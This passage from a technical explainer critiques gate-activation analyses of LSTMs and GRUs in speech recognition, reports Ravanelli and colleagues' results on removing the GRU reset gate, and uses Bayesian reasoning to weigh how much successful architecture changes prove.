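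In one of Wu and King's comparisons, listeners preferred the LSTM without peepholes to the simplified unit by 51.7% to 40.5% ($p$ = 0.0018), which is significant even after allowing for ten comparisons. This contradicts their claim that the simplified unit is as good as any of the others.

### A redundant gate in the GRU

Ravanelli and colleagues suspected that a GRU for speech recognition doesn't need its reset gate. Speech changes slowly from frame to frame, so the network rarely needs to discard the past completely. A low update gate can also give more weight to the current input, much as a low reset gate does. They plotted the average values of the two gates for part of one utterance and saw them rise and fall together.

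A follow-up paper, *Light Gated Recurrent Units for Speech Recognition* (Ravanelli, Brakel and colleagues, 2018), measured this redundancy on many sentences. It averaged each gate's activations over units, and the cross-correlation between the two averages peaked at about 66% of the peak of the update gate's autocorrelation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula doesn't subtract each gate's mean. An update gate fixed at 0.6 and a reset gate fixed at 0.4 would give 67%, although neither ever moves. Averaging over units is also a problem, because if the update gates rise in half the units and the reset gates rise in the other half, the two averages rise together even though the two gates don't rise together in any single unit.

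The better evidence is what happened when they removed the reset gate and retrained the network. They also tested a third version, in which they replaced the candidate's tanh with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged:

| Error rate | GRU | No reset gate | No reset gate, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones, clear speech | 16.7% | 16.7% | 15.8% |
| Words, simulated distant speech | 22.5% | 22.0% | 21.4% |
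| Words, real distant speech | 28.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |
| Words, noisy public places | 23.3% | 23.0% | 20.0% |

Removing the gate did no harm and may have helped slightly on distant speech. In the network for clear speech, it cut the parameters from 10.3 to 7.4 million and the time for one pass through the training data from 580 to 390 seconds. Most of the accuracy gain came from ReLU, which is unrelated to the gate plot. In noisy places, removing the gate accounted for only 0.3 of the 3.3 points.

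These results show that a GRU can learn to recognise speech as well without a reset gate as with one. They don't show that the gate had no effect in the original GRU, since other weights can compensate for its absence during retraining. Fixing the gate at its average value in the trained GRU, without retraining, would test whether it had an effect. The experiment also provides little evidence about how long a GRU remembers because, as *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) points out, the direct path for long-term memory remains after the reset gate is removed.

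### How much a successful change proves

In all three cases, the plots were a useful source of hypotheses, and some of the resulting networks performed better or needed less computation. How much a success supports the original interpretation depends on how likely a success would be if the interpretation were wrong. Suppose the interpretation starts with a 50% chance of being right, and a change has an 80% chance of helping if it is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. A success then raises the chance that the interpretation is right to only about 62%. The success is even weaker evidence if the researchers tried several changes and published only those that worked.

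A more specific prediction can support an interpretation much more strongly. If the predicted result has an 80% chance of appearing when the interpretation is right and a 10% chance when it is wrong, seeing it raises the probability that the interpretation is right from 50% to about 89%. "Shorter memory helps, so limiting retention should lower the error rate even when the order of updates stays the same" is closer to this kind of prediction than "making the LSTM more like a GRU should help". Ravanelli and colleagues came closest to such a test, because they removed the gate they considered unnecessary, changed nothing else in that comparison, and repeated the training.
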